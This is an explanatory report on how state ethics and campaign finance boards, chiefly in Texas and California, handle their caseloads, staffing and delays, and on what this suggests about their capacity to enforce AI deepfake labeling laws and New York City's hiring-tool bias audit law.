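# Can small state agencies enforce technical AI rules? The record of ethics and campaign boards

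## What state ethics and campaign boards do, and which AI rules they enforce

State ethics commissions, campaign finance boards and election offices (all called "boards" here) enforce American states' rules on political money, lobbying and official conduct. Most of their work is collecting and publishing reports from candidates, political committees, lobbyists and officeholders, and penalizing people who file late, falsely or not at all. Since 2019 states have also passed laws on artificial intelligence, and legislatures have given some of them to the boards to enforce. These mostly concern campaign deepfakes, which are images, audio or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Many of these laws are technical AI rules, meaning that an enforcer can show a breach only by establishing how somebody used, built or tested an AI system. The boards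 do not have long experience of proving such things, but they have decades of public records on how they handle their older duties.

### The boards and the people they police

The Texas Ethics Commission, which dates from 1992, has eight appointed members. According to its *Agency Strategic Plan* (2026), the governor appoints four, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two each. They must choose equal numbers from lists that Republican and Democratic legislators submit. The members serve staggered four-year terms and vote on cases, while a staff of about 31 does the daily work. The commission handles civil enforcement against state and local candidates, officers, political committees and lobbyists, and its electronic filing system has more than 49,000 active users. California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) and Washington's Public Disclosure Commission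 are similar bodies.

Some states have much the same arrangement under a different name, as Minnesota does with its Campaign Finance and Public Disclosure Board. Others, such as Michigan and Colorado, leave campaign finance enforcement to an election division under the secretary of state. The secretary runs the state's elections and is usually a partisan who has to run for office under the rules the division enforces.

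### One case from start to finish

California officials must report large payments that others make to charities or public programs at the officials' request. Governor Gavin Newsom filed some of these reports between 64 and 229 days late, according to 660 AM The Answer's *California governor fined for failure to report donations*. Boards routinely handle late reports, and this case went through the usual steps, though few respondents are governors.

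Enforcement starts when someone notices a possible violation. Another office referred Newsom's late reports to the Enforcement Division of California's FPPC. The division handles more than 2,500 complaints and referrals a year from citizens, other agencies and the media, and it can also open investigations on its own initiative. The Texas Ethics Commission is stricter and rejects anonymous complaints and those in which the complainant cannot identify the accused, so it would often reject a complaint about an unsigned deepfake.

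Intake staff then decide whether to open a case. In January and February 2026, they opened 182 cases and rejected 143 complaints and referrals, according to the FPPC's *Executive Staff Report* (2026). In Texas, the executive director decides whether the commission has jurisdiction. Complainants whose paperwork doesn't meet the requirements have 21 days to resubmit it, according to the flow chart in the Texas Ethics Commission's *Complaint Enforcement Process* (2017).

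In the investigation that follows, an investigator writes a summary, a supervisor reviews it, and a commission lawyer evaluates it, according to the FPPC's *Enforcement directives*. When the charge is lateness, this mostly means comparing two dates. Newsom had filed the missing reports before the referrals arrived, and the FPPC credited that as a good-faith effort. In other cases, investigators have to reconstruct more of what happened. In its final order on a 2024 candidate for Skagit County commissioner, Washington's Public Disclosure Commission found that the committee's registered treasurer had never communicated with staff or filed any of its contribution and spending reports, all of which another man had filed. Even in that case, the evidence was a registration form, a set of filings and the staff's own correspondence.

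After reviewing the summary, the lawyers either draft a memo closing the case or ask for authority to settle. Under the FPPC's timetable, the respondent has 30 days to answer an offer, the agency has 30 days to consider a counteroffer, and the respondent has 30 more to consider the reply. At 90 days, staff stop negotiating and begin probable cause proceedings, unless the enforcement chief finds good reason to allow another 30. Many ordinary cases settle by stipulation, a written agreement on the facts and the penalty. The San Francisco Ethics Commission, a city body, works in a similar way. Its *Stipulation, Decision and Order* (2026) concerns a film commissioner who had filed his financial disclosures but missed the April 2025 deadline for an ethics training certificate and a second declaration.

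According to the FPPC's *Enforcement Division* page, staff can close a weak case with no action or an advisory letter, and can send a warning letter when the violation is real but minor. Of the 89 cases that California staff closed in the first two months of 2026, 36 ended with a warning and 29 with no action, so at most about a quarter ended in fines. In other cases, the division may seek a fine of up to $5,000 per violation, and the appointed commissioners must approve the amount. In Newsom's case, the FPPC charged 18 counts at $1,750 each, for a total of $31,500, about a third of the maximum. It counted only payments above $50,000 because he had acted during a state of emergency.

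Respondents can contest a case. In Texas, a case that does not settle goes to a formal hearing before the commission, and the loser can appeal to a district court in Travis County, which considers the whole case from the beginning.

The last step in enforcement is collecting the fine. The FPPC's *Enforcement Policy Goals* describes how this works in California. If someone ignores a case and then doesn't pay the fine that the commission imposes by default, staff ask a superior court clerk to enter a judgment and then send the case to collections. The Texas commission cannot sue to collect its own fines and instead refers them to the attorney general, who decides whether to pursue them.

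### What each kind of AI rule asks an enforcer to establish

This routine works best when the violation is a late or missing document. Violations of AI rules vary a good deal in how closely they fit that description.

The most common kind of AI rule requires a label on campaign ads made with AI. California requires political committees to print "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*. Legislators put this rule in the Political Reform Act, which the FPPC already enforces, alongside older rules on naming who paid for an ad. The FPPC already fines committees under those older rules, including $687 in one recent case for three advertising counts and two missing semiannual statements. Anyone can see that an ad has no label, but it is harder to show that the ad needed one, because that depends on how the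 ad was made.

How hard these rules are to enforce depends on how they are drafted. As Kuckuk (2025) told Vermont legislators, states variously regulate "synthetic", "doctored", "fabricated" or "materially deceptive" media, and some of the statutes do not mention AI at all. Under a statute that doesn't, an enforcer may need to prove only that the scene never happened. In *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, Gardner and Cleland (2026) argue against laws that define the technology, because deceivers can avoid a narrow definition by switching tools, while a broad one covers ordinary photo editing. Colorado's law requires an advertisement's metadata, the descriptive information stored inside the file, to identify the AI tool and the date and time of creation, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. This gives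 an investigator evidence when an advertiser has complied in part, but not when the advertiser removed the metadata or never added it.

Louisiana gave two similar AI campaign laws to different enforcers, a choice that can look arbitrary. A May 2026 law requires a disclosure at the start of campaign calls that use AI to reproduce a public figure's voice. The state's board of ethics enforces it and can impose a civil fine of as much as $2,500 on a first-time violator and $5,000 on a repeat violator. A June 2026 law requires a warning on certain AI-made campaign advertisements, and local district attorneys decide whether to prosecute violations, which carry penalties of up to two years in prison. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) describes both laws. Both raise nearly the same technical question, whether AI made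 the material, but a criminal conviction requires much more proof than a civil fine.

A second kind of rule bans certain imitations even when they are labeled, though often only near an election. Texas applies its ban in the 30 days before a vote. Maryland's law, in force since June 2026, covers only people who knowingly or recklessly made, used or passed on a deepfake to spread materially false information, and who intended a result such as swaying someone's vote. It also requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, but doesn't define harm. The enforcer therefore has to prove the person's state of mind as well as the fabrication. Maryland's election administrator is separately responsible for publicly correcting credibly reported misinformation about voting. The administrator can also ask a court to order its removal, though not against online services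 that host other people's posts.

Boards share enforcement of both kinds of rule with others, and are often not the main enforcers. In most states, a candidate depicted in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for the advertisement, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). In Maryland, only the state can act.

Two other kinds of AI rule don't concern campaigns. New York City requires employers to obtain a bias audit, a statistical test of whether a hiring tool selects some groups less often than others. To prove a breach, an enforcer must find out that an employer used such a tool and that nobody had tested it, and outsiders may not be able to see either fact. The other kind applies to AI developers. In July 2026 Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large AI companies to write frameworks for reducing risk and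 undergo yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). Its sponsors followed similar legislation in California and New York (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). An enforcer can discover a missing framework by asking for it, but to show that a framework is false, it must learn what the company did when it tested its models.

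| Kind of rule | What an enforcer must establish | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing label on AI-made campaign advertising | The law covers the advertisement, AI made or altered it, and it has no proper label | Campaign board (California); ethics board for calls and district attorneys for advertisements (Louisiana); in many states the depicted candidate, by lawsuit |
| Banned imitation near an election | The scene is fabricated but realistic, the timing falls within the law, and the maker or distributor had the required intent | Prosecutors or the attorney general (Maryland, Minnesota); in Texas also the ethics commission, in civil cases |
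| Missing bias audit of a hiring tool | The employer used a covered tool and nobody audited it | City consumer protection agency (New York City) |
| Missing or false safety document from an AI developer | The law covers the developer, and the document is absent or contradicts what the developer did | State attorney general (California, New York) |

### How many states have election deepfake laws

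As of June 2026, 31 states had election deepfake laws, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Twenty-eight required a disclosure, and three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) prohibited certain deepfakes even with a disclosure. Other counts from the same year differ, mostly because of their dates. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* gave 28 on January 9. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a bill-by-bill list, shows five more states enacting their first such laws between March and June (Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont), for a total of 33. Ryan (2026) reported the same total on July 30 in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*. But two of the 33 laws are no longer in effect. Massachusetts let its law expire in February 2025, and a court struck down Hawaii's. That leaves 31, the number Gardner and Cleland were still using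 on November 3.

Some of the remaining laws are legally uncertain. In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez permanently blocked one California law against deceptive election content, holding that it violated the First Amendment. He also found that federal law protecting online platforms overrode another. The state has appealed. Neither ruling concerned the label requirement in the Political Reform Act. After Mendez's first order in the case, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, judged the Texas and Minnesota bans vulnerable.

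### What the Texas commission reported about its own laws

In 2019 Texas passed one of the first election deepfake laws and placed it in the part of the Election Code that its ethics commission enforces. Yet in June 2026 the commission told state leaders that many laws under its jurisdiction are more than 50 years old, and that the result "fails to clearly reach modern issues" such as robocalls, artificial intelligence and fraudulent political committees. It noted that the code still refers to diskettes and that legislators last amended the definition of "political advertising" in 2003, to add communications on internet websites. Since then, text messaging and social media have spread and deepfakes have appeared.

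An agency that asks for broader laws has an interest in describing its present ones as inadequate, but the gap here is easy to check. The 2019 Texas provision covers only deepfake videos. Louisiana's ethics board can now punish the use of a cloned voice in a phone call, but the Texas commission would have to fit such a call under some older advertising rule. Texas does have an AI rule, so the doubt is about how much AI-made campaign material falls outside it.

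### Why the boards' record is evidence

The boards' history is relevant to AI because they enforce some AI rules themselves, in at least California, Louisiana and Texas, and because they have long regulated people who know more than they do. A campaign treasurer knows where the money went, just as an advertiser knows which software made a video, and the board learns these facts only from a filing, an outside complaint or its own investigation. The comparison is weaker for AI developers, who have far more money and expertise than a city council campaign, and whose violations a clerk cannot spot by checking a date. The boards' failures with simple duties are therefore probably a better guide to AI enforcement than their successes. In Texas, for example, businesses seeking certain government contracts have had to file a form since 2016 naming the people with a financial interest in them. The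 ethics commission receives more than 130,000 of these forms a year, and about half name nobody. The commission believes that noncompliance is widespread, but the legislature gave neither it nor any other agency the power to enforce the requirement.

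## Staff, caseload and delay

A board with the legal power to punish a violation also needs staff with the time and skill to pursue it. One can judge whether a board has enough of both by listing its duties, counting its staff by skill, and using the number of cases that arrive and close each year to estimate how long a new case will wait. Boards publish most of these figures in budget requests and monthly reports.

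### Estimating the wait

The estimate uses Little's law, a rule from the study of queues. The average number of open cases equals the number that arrive each year multiplied by the average number of years a case stays open. A board that opens 100 cases a year and takes two years to close each will have about 200 open at any time. Dividing open cases by yearly arrivals therefore gives the average time a case stays open.

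California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) had about 1,019 open cases in September 2026, according to its *Executive Staff Reports* (2026). It opened 1,302 cases in 2025 and closed 1,268. Dividing the open cases by the number opened in 2025 gives an estimated average of a little over nine months per case. This method is exact only over a long period in which the caseload stays constant, but the estimate should be close because the FPPC opened only 34 more cases than it closed in 2025. At the slower pace of August 2026, when it opened 87 cases, the same calculation gives nearly 12 months.

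Few cases actually take the average time. The agency also reports how many cases from each year remain open, and those counts can be set beside the number it opened in that year:

| Year opened | Cases opened | Still open in June 2026 | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,185 | 17 | 1% |
| 2022 | 990 | 67 | 7% |
| 2023 | 831 | 113 | 14% |
| 2024 | 1,403 | 220 | 16% |
| 2025 | 1,302 | 265 | 20% |

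Four in five of the 2025 cases had closed by the middle of 2026. The rest will probably close slowly. In June 2025 the agency had 295 open cases from 2024, and a year later 220 were still open. A case that staff don't close early seems to have only about a one-in-four chance of closing in the following year.

A complaint about an AI-made advertisement could end up in either group, and even a simple violation can take years to resolve. Among the small settlements that California staff presented in September 2026, one charged a judicial candidate $1,340 for bypassing the campaign bank account and filing late, in a case opened the same year. Another charged a taxpayers' association in Yorba Linda $635 for reporting failures and for flyers and mailers without the required advertising disclosures. The missing disclosures were the closest violation in the batch to a missing AI label and raised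 no technical question, but the case dated from 2023.

Estimates of waiting time are less reliable for very small boards, because a few busy months can change them. North Dakota's Ethics Commission has three employees (an executive director, a general counsel and an operations administrator). It had 29 complaints pending in the late summer of 2026, according to Dura (2026), *North Dakota Ethics Commission plans to ask for more staff, citing workload*. It received 84 complaints in 2025 but only 34 in the twelve months to June 2026, so the estimated wait is four months or ten, depending on the period used. Some of the pending complaints date from 2023. The commission also changed its counting rule in 2024 so that each complaint can concern only one person, which makes the rise from 41 complaints that year to 84 in 2025 hard to interpret.

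The commission has three employees. Of the 34 complaints, 18 concerned people it has no authority to investigate. Staff carried out 14 investigations and found no violations. In August 2026, bots flooded the commission's website with phony form submissions for two days, and staff had to inspect more than 24,000 emails in case real submissions were mixed in. An office that depends on outsiders to report violations has to keep accepting public submissions, and flooding it with fake ones now costs almost nothing.

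### Who works at the Texas Ethics Commission

Besides enforcement, the Texas commission's staff receive and publish disclosure reports, draft rules and advisory opinions, audit randomly chosen filings and hear appeals against fines for late filing. Each year they also answer roughly 39,000 requests for technical help, 10,000 for legal guidance and more than 500 for public records.

Sources differ on how many reports the Texas Ethics Commission handles. Its June 2026 strategic plan gives an average of nearly 98,000 disclosure documents a year between fiscal 2021 and 2025. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Texas Ethics Commission Sunset Staff Report* (2024) counted 168,045 for fiscal 2023 alone, but 137,966 of those were contractor forms that no agency can enforce, which leaves about 30,000. The Texas Ethics Commission's newest budget document, *Legislative Appropriations Request Fiscal Years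 2028 and 2029* (2026), gives 34,873 for fiscal 2025. The range of 30,000 to 35,000 is the useful one for judging enforcement because it covers the reports that can lead to a penalty.

The budget request also includes a staff chart for September 2026:

| Division | Authorized posts | Who fills them |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 7.4 | Director, four attorneys, two legal assistants, part-time auditor |
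| General counsel | 7 | General counsel, four other attorney posts (one vacant), two legal assistants |
| Computer services | 6 | Director, three programmers, project manager, systems administrator |
| Disclosure filing | 6 | Director (vacant), manager, three program specialists (one vacant), administrative assistant |
| Administration | 5 | Executive director, finance director, two support officers, budget analyst |

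About a third of the staff are attorneys. The enforcement division has nobody whose job is to examine digital evidence. The six people in computer services maintain the electronic filing system, its database and the agency's website, help filers who have trouble using them, and look after the office's own computers. The commission spent $1.43 million on information resources in fiscal 2025 and $926,000 on enforcement, but most of the information resources money keeps the filing system running. An outside vendor is responsible for changing the system's code and charges $150 an hour for improvements. The commission told budget officials that its programmers and systems administrator are "fully occupied" and cannot take on sustained data analysis, so they are unlikely to have time to analyze a suspicious video.

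In 2023 the legislature cut the commission's staff cap from 34.4 posts to 28.4, and in 2025 it restored three: two attorneys and a project manager for technology. The cut was less severe in practice than on paper, since the commission had employed only 25 people in fiscal 2023 and the Sunset staff described the lower cap as matching its usual staffing. The commission's trouble filling its posts is a better sign of weakness. It estimates that it filled 29.3 of 31.4 posts over fiscal 2026, and it attributes the vacancies to a lack of qualified or interested applicants.

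Pay explains some of this. The commission's three programmers earn an average of $91,333, against about $104,000 for programmers across state government and $115,000 in the private sector. Its attorneys earn about $24,000 less than the median attorney in Travis County, where the agency sits. The commission also reports 38.7 percent turnover "between fiscal year 2025 and 2026", which appears to be 11 departures divided by the old cap of 28.4 posts. If those departures were spread over two fiscal years, the annual rate was closer to 19 percent. Turnover had averaged 14 percent over the previous five years, below the rate for state government as a whole.

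In an agency this small, which employees leave matters more than how many do. Two directors who are already eligible to retire have worked there for 31 and 15 years, and between them they obtained, managed and built many of the agency's computer systems. The commission expects it would need at least four new people to cover their work.

In the June plan the commission asked for a chief technology officer and another programmer. They would have managed contracts and planned software projects, so even this request would not have produced an investigator who understands AI. By August the commission had dropped the chief technology officer. The seven extra items in its budget request start with pay rises, and the only new technical post is a web administrator who would double as a data analyst. The commission wants to fund this post by recovering the money for an attorney on its legal helpline,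 a position it gave up after a retirement to meet a required 3 percent cut. The analyst would build the website and search disclosure data for patterns that bear on compliance, which comes closer to technical enforcement than anything the agency has now. The commission also wants $60,000 over two years for an AI platform to summarize documents, review evidence and help with drafting. The platform could save lawyers time on ordinary cases, but it would not identify the software an advertiser had used.

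### More complaints for the same lawyers

Complaints to the Texas commission have grown much faster than its staff. The June plan gives an average of 313.5 a year for fiscal 2020 through 2023, then 592 for fiscal 2024 and 2025, and an expected 725 for fiscal 2026. The wording doesn't make clear whether 592 is a yearly average or a two-year total, but it must be a yearly average, because the commission compares it directly with the one-year figure of 725 to get a rise of 22 percent. A two-year total would also mean only 296 complaints a year, fewer than the 390 that Sunset staff counted for fiscal 2023, even though complaints were rising.

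The Texas Ethics Commission's August budget request lowers the fiscal 2026 projection slightly, to 702 complaints, and forecasts about 845 a year for 2028 and 2029. The commission designed its current budget for 500. It measures the growth from fiscal 2021, an unusually quiet year with 192 complaints. An earlier budget request gave an average of 255 a year for fiscal 2017 through 2021. Even from that average, complaints have nearly tripled.

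The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) counted five attorneys working on enforcement. At 702 complaints a year, each would get about 140, or nearly three a week, on top of the appeals and audits. Many complaints end at intake because the commission has no jurisdiction or the paperwork is defective, but staff still have to read them. The commission must tell both sides within five business days whether it will accept a complaint, and in fiscal 2025 it met that deadline every time. It also put 99.99 percent of reports online within two days. These are successes, but they measure how fast the agency sorts and posts documents. A complaint counts as "processed" once the notice goes out, long before it is decided.

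Comparing states by complaints per employee can mislead. California's FPPC received 2,428 complaints and referrals in 2025 and had 109 employees in its 2024-25 budget, or about 22 per employee, and the Texas ratio is also about 22. But well over half of California's total were referrals from other offices, many of them about late or missing financial disclosures, while Texas fines late filers automatically, without a complaint. A complaint in Texas is therefore likely to take more work than a typical complaint or referral in California.

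Texas law also gives the commission 120 days after the accused person answers a complaint to propose a settlement or dismiss the case. If staff send written questions, the 120 days start again when the answers arrive. If the commission received 702 complaints in a year and each stayed open for exactly 120 days, by Little's law it would have about 231 open at once, or 46 for each enforcement attorney. The actual number depends on how many complaints it rejects at intake and how often the 120 days restart.

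A bill introduced in the Texas Senate in 2025 would have ended the restarts. The commission estimated that it would need two more enforcement attorneys, costing about $295,000 a year, because it would have to fight over evidence in hearings or in court to avoid mandatory dismissals. Restarts are important for technical AI rules because the commission has to ask the advertiser how the video was made, and one answer will often lead to another question. If the clock kept running, an advertiser could win a dismissal by answering slowly.

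### The reforms that failed in 2025

Texas's Sunset Advisory Commission, a panel made up mainly of legislators, periodically reviews state agencies and proposes changes to the laws that govern them. In 2024, its staff found the state's ethics commission generally well run. They mainly criticized the statutes, which they said kept the agency busy with minor reporting errors at the expense of serious violations. The staff had found many of the same problems in 2012, and the governor vetoed the resulting bill the next year.

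The new bill did not reach the governor. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025), it failed to pass, and the next review is 12 years away. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Texas Ethics Commission* lists what happened to each proposal. Among the failures were requirements that the agency:

- rank violations by seriousness
- investigate complaints in order of their risk to full and accurate disclosure
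- adopt a penalty matrix, a table matching fines to violations
- set timetables for exchanging evidence

Lawmakers also left the audit system unchanged and did not pass a proposal to make filers hand over supporting records at the commission's request. Most of the proposals that survived were instructions to the commission that needed no new law, such as planning for its computer systems, offering filers more training, and using its data to improve compliance. The legislature paid for one new attorney to staff the legal helpline, but the commission gave up a post of that kind a year later. The failed bill would have cost about $230,000 over two years, which is unlikely to be why it failed.

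Two of these failures directly affect the enforcement of AI rules. State law does not rank complaints, so it does not tell the commission to take up a fabricated video in the last week of a campaign before a transposed figure in an expense report. Both come in as sworn complaints and go to the same five lawyers. Filers also have no general duty to produce records on request, so staff must go through the formal complaint process before asking a campaign for its advertising invoices or editing files.

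The State Auditor's Office audited the ethics commission separately and agreed with the Sunset staff that the commission needed better contract management, technology leadership and more competitive pay. Their agreement makes the commission's own complaints about its capacity easier to believe.

### How California reduced its caseload

California offers the best evidence that a board can reduce a large backlog of old cases, and also shows the possible drawbacks of doing so. In a 2024 analysis, the nonprofit news organization CalMatters found that the FPPC's caseload had peaked at 1,874 in April 2020. At the 2021 rate of new cases, a caseload that size implies an average wait of about 19 months. Of the cases the agency resolved between 2017 and 2023, 15 percent took more than two years, and the longest took almost seven.

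The worst example CalMatters described involved Isaac Galvan, a Compton city council member who spent more than $55,000 of campaign money on personal expenses and repeatedly failed to file reports. The agency opened the case in February 2016, assigned it that September and wrote an investigation plan in June 2017. It announced the violations in July 2022. By then, voters had re-elected Galvan twice and a judge had removed him from office for unrelated election fraud. Galvan was hard to find and slow to produce records, but the agency's leaders accepted that they should have assigned staff sooner.

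In another case, a campaign handed over its records in 2021 and then heard nothing for three years. By the time staff contacted the campaign again, one witness could no longer remember the details of the contributions. Evidence of how someone made a video would probably disappear at least as fast, since people delete files and close accounts.

Some causes of the agency's delays were beyond its control. On a single day in 2015, the secretary of state referred 2,460 committees that had not paid a $50 annual fee, almost five times as many referrals as all other agencies combined sent that year. The job of enforcing the fee went back to the secretary of state in 2021. Even a simple rule can overwhelm an enforcement office if another body reports every breach, and the same could happen if software flagged every unlabeled AI advertisement. A 2018 law on the text, color and size of disclosures in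 campaign advertisements also added work.

Other causes were internal. Overloaded intake staff opened cases they should have rejected because passing on a doubtful case felt safer than closing it. New employees didn't know the law well, and staff complained about layers of approval and a slow recordkeeping system. In 2022 some staff proposed closing every case with violations more than three years old, unless the agency had already issued a probable cause report. Colleagues objected that earlier mass closures had not fixed the underlying problem. Outside auditors reviewed the agency only once in its first 50 years, in 1998.

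In 2022 the commissioners ordered a 75 percent cut in cases opened before 2023 and capped the cases carried over each year at 625. More employees helped, as the staff grew from 66 in 2017-18 to 109 in 2024-25 and the budget from $11.8 million to $19.6 million, although much of the increase came with new duties. By the end of May 2024 the agency had closed 68 percent of the old cases and had 917 cases open in all.

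The total has since risen again to 1,019. Backlog, meaning cases open longer than the agency's own target, is only part of that total. But at the end of March 2026, 778 cases from 2025 or earlier were still open. If the cap covers all cases carried from one year into the next, the agency started 2026 at least 150 over it. The number of cases from 2022 or earlier continued to fall, from 169 to 92 in the year to June 2026. So the agency has mostly kept its promise to clear its oldest cases, but it has struggled to keep newer ones from aging.

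It also closed cases more leniently. A quarter of closed cases ended with a penalty in 2021 (269 of 1,058), compared with 8 percent in 2025 (97 of 1,268). Warning letters rose from 475 to 741 over the same period, and 263 cases in 2025 ended with the violator completing an educational course. The enforcement chief at the time told commissioners that staff sent warnings only where they would have been justified before, and attributed the increase partly to a decision to clear minor cases first.

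The agency's chair argued that closing minor cases quickly frees staff for serious ones. The figures give this limited support. Average penalties rose from about $1,800 per case in 2021 to $5,600 in 2025, which suggests that the agency now reserves fines for worse conduct. But the number of "mainline" penalty cases, those too serious for the agency's simplified track, fell from 32 to 20. Serious cases take years, so some may still be pending.

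### When the rule matters only before the vote

Much of a board's work is useful even when it is late. A financial report that appears a year late still tells the public who paid for a campaign, and journalists and opponents can use it. But a faked video of a candidate does most of its harm before the polls close, so a ruling after the election comes too late to prevent that harm.

Even without a backlog, the normal procedure is too slow to punish an election deepfake before the vote. Texas bans these deepfakes only in the 30 days before a vote, but the commission has 120 days to propose a settlement, starting only after the accused has answered. California allows 90 days for offers and replies in negotiations, after the investigation. A board that met every deadline would normally not punish a late-October deepfake until the following year.

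Complaints also arrive when staff have the least time for them. California's agency received 653 complaints in 2023, 1,456 in the election year of 2024, and 910 in 2025. In August 2026, with another general election approaching, staff received 39 sworn complaints and needed more than the 14 days the law allows to respond to about 19. As of 2024, neither state law nor its own regulations explicitly required the agency to finish cases before elections, and 19 of the 305 candidates for the legislature and Congress on that November's ballot had open cases. Delay is also unfair to innocent candidates, who have to campaign under an unresolved accusation.

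Penalties after the election can still deter violations in the next campaign if candidates expect them and mind paying. Some don't seem to mind much. California's treasurer, Fiona Ma, paid $11,500 for failing to disclose more than $860,000 in payments during her 2018 campaign. She told CalMatters that she had expected a fine at some point, "so just send me the bill", and called it a cost of doing business in elected office. An advertiser who thinks a fake video might decide a close race could go further and break the rules deliberately, treating the fine as an expense.

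Boards can move faster if a court helps. Shortly before the November 2012 election, the FPPC obtained an emergency ruling from the California Supreme Court that forced groups associated with the Koch brothers, major conservative donors, to disclose $11 million in illegal spending on two ballot measures. Voters learned of the spending before they voted, and the $1 million fine followed a year later. Getting an urgent order first and a fine later would suit deepfakes, since the depicted candidate needs a label or a correction before the vote. But the California case was one large dispute, and a board with five enforcement lawyers could not take every contested video to court in the last weeks of a campaign.

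## Finding violations

Before a board can investigate, someone has to notice a possible violation. Usually someone outside the agency complains, or staff check filings against deadlines, audit a random selection of filings, or look for violations on their own. Other offices also refer cases, but they have to find them in one of the same ways. Each method misses some violations, and most of these methods miss most breaches of technical AI rules.

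### How cases start

The San Francisco Ethics Commission publishes the origins of its cases. Zumwalt (2026), in *Quarterly Enforcement Report*, counted 136 matters that the commission opened between July 2025 and July 2026. Complaints from the public led to 91 of them, or two thirds. Staff opened the other 45 after reading news reports and public disclosures, doing their own research, receiving audit findings or dealing with the people they regulate. Ten of the 45 seem to have been referrals, nine of them from the city controller's whistleblower program. Two months later Cheung (2026), in *Quarterly Enforcement Report*, listed 109 complaints, 36 matters that staff opened themselves and, separately, 11 referrals, which fits that reading. If so, 18 of the 20 matters that the commission opened in the nine weeks between the two reports came from complaints, and staff found only one.

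Complaint-driven enforcement, in which an agency acts only on complaints, works when people outside the agency can see a violation, recognize it and report it to the right office. The chances of each step multiply, so if people notice one violation in ten, report one in ten of those, and send half of their reports to the right office, the agency learns of one violation in 200.

Rival candidates improve all of these odds because they watch each other closely and know where to complain, so a board that depends on complaints will hear more about people with active opponents. Rivals may also complain for tactical reasons. Texas law bars the state's ethics commission from disclosing complaint proceedings and most of their outcomes, partly to stop people from using complaints as weapons. Complainants often publicize their own complaints anyway, according to the Texas Ethics Commission.

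An automatic check doesn't depend on a complaint, but the agency must know who has to file and by when. In early 2026 San Francisco staff rebuilt their program for officials who fail to file statements of economic interests. They worked with the mayor's office to press members of city boards and commissions to file, and by June more than 99 percent of filers had complied. Staff then opened nine cases against people who had not, about a quarter of the matters they started themselves that year. This kind of check finds missing and late documents, but it can find a false one only if the figures contradict each other or some other record.

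Random audits can find errors that nobody outside the agency has noticed. When a random audit in Texas finds a problem, staff tell the filer how to correct it or, if necessary, ask the commission to open a case. Random selection also lets an agency estimate how common violations are, which it cannot do from complaints. If auditors find serious errors in 10 of 100 randomly chosen reports, probably between 5 and 18 percent of all reports contain them. But the sample includes only people who filed, and because Texas filers do not have to hand over supporting records on request, a false report could pass if it was complete and filed on time.

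Staff who search actively can look for anything, if they have the time and know what to look for. By reading filings closely, the Texas commission has found that a growing number of political committees raise money by promising to support candidates and then spend most of it on their own organizers. The commission has no authority over that kind of fraud, so the discovery has not led to cases. San Francisco now plans more data-driven investigations and software-assisted searches, and Texas plans to review filings automatically. Both plans rely heavily on disclosure reports, which list payments but seldom describe how a vendor made an advertisement.

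Applied to AI rules, the four methods differ a good deal in what they can reach:

| Violation | Outside complaint | Check of filings | Random audit | Active search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign advertisement lacks an AI label | Likely if the candidate it depicts sees it | No; reports don't list the software | Only if auditors can demand production files | Possible for public advertisements, hard for calls and private messages |
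| Employer uses a hiring tool without a bias audit | Unlikely; applicants rarely know about the tool | No; employers file nothing with the city | No; nobody has a list of users to sample | Possible, by questioning employers and vendors |
| Employer posts a poor bias audit | Unlikely without statistical training | Only if the audit is out of date | Yes, among employers that posted one | Yes |
| AI developer publishes a false safety document | Possible, mainly from employees | No | Only with access to internal records | Only with access to internal records |

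### What New York City requires of employers

The best-documented attempt to enforce a technical AI rule is the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021*. It regulates "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to replace or substantially assist human decisions about hiring and promotion. The city delayed enforcement twice while it wrote the rules, then began in July 2023.

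DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out three duties for an employer that uses such a tool. The employer must have an independent auditor carry out a yearly bias audit covering sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates in the city that the tool will assess them and which characteristics it measures. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

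The law does not set a passing mark, so an employer that publishes terrible results has complied with it, although other discrimination laws still apply. The drafters expected that publishing the results would lead applicants to avoid biased employers, and that employers would therefore buy fairer tools.

The rules also leave employers a lot of room to decide that the law does not cover them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. It might therefore cover only one of two employers that bought the same software, so an investigator who proved that a company had the software would still have to learn how its managers used the scores.

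### What job seekers could find

In *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute tested how much of this the public could see. They built a list of 511 employers, mostly companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, and drew 391 at random. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents as a job applicant would. After an hour of training, each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

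The students found bias audits from 18 of the 391 employers (5 percent), notices from 13 (3 percent), and both from 11. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, then emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. The 26 replies revealed two more audits, so the students' figures are somewhat too low. A job seeker without their training would probably have found fewer audits and notices.

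The 95 percent of employers that posted no audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer may use no hiring tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it prefers to keep private. Someone outside the company can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance," meaning that the public can count the employers that visibly comply but not the ones that break the law. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 wrote that the law did not apply to them. Posted audits can be ambiguous too, since one employer published its audit under a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

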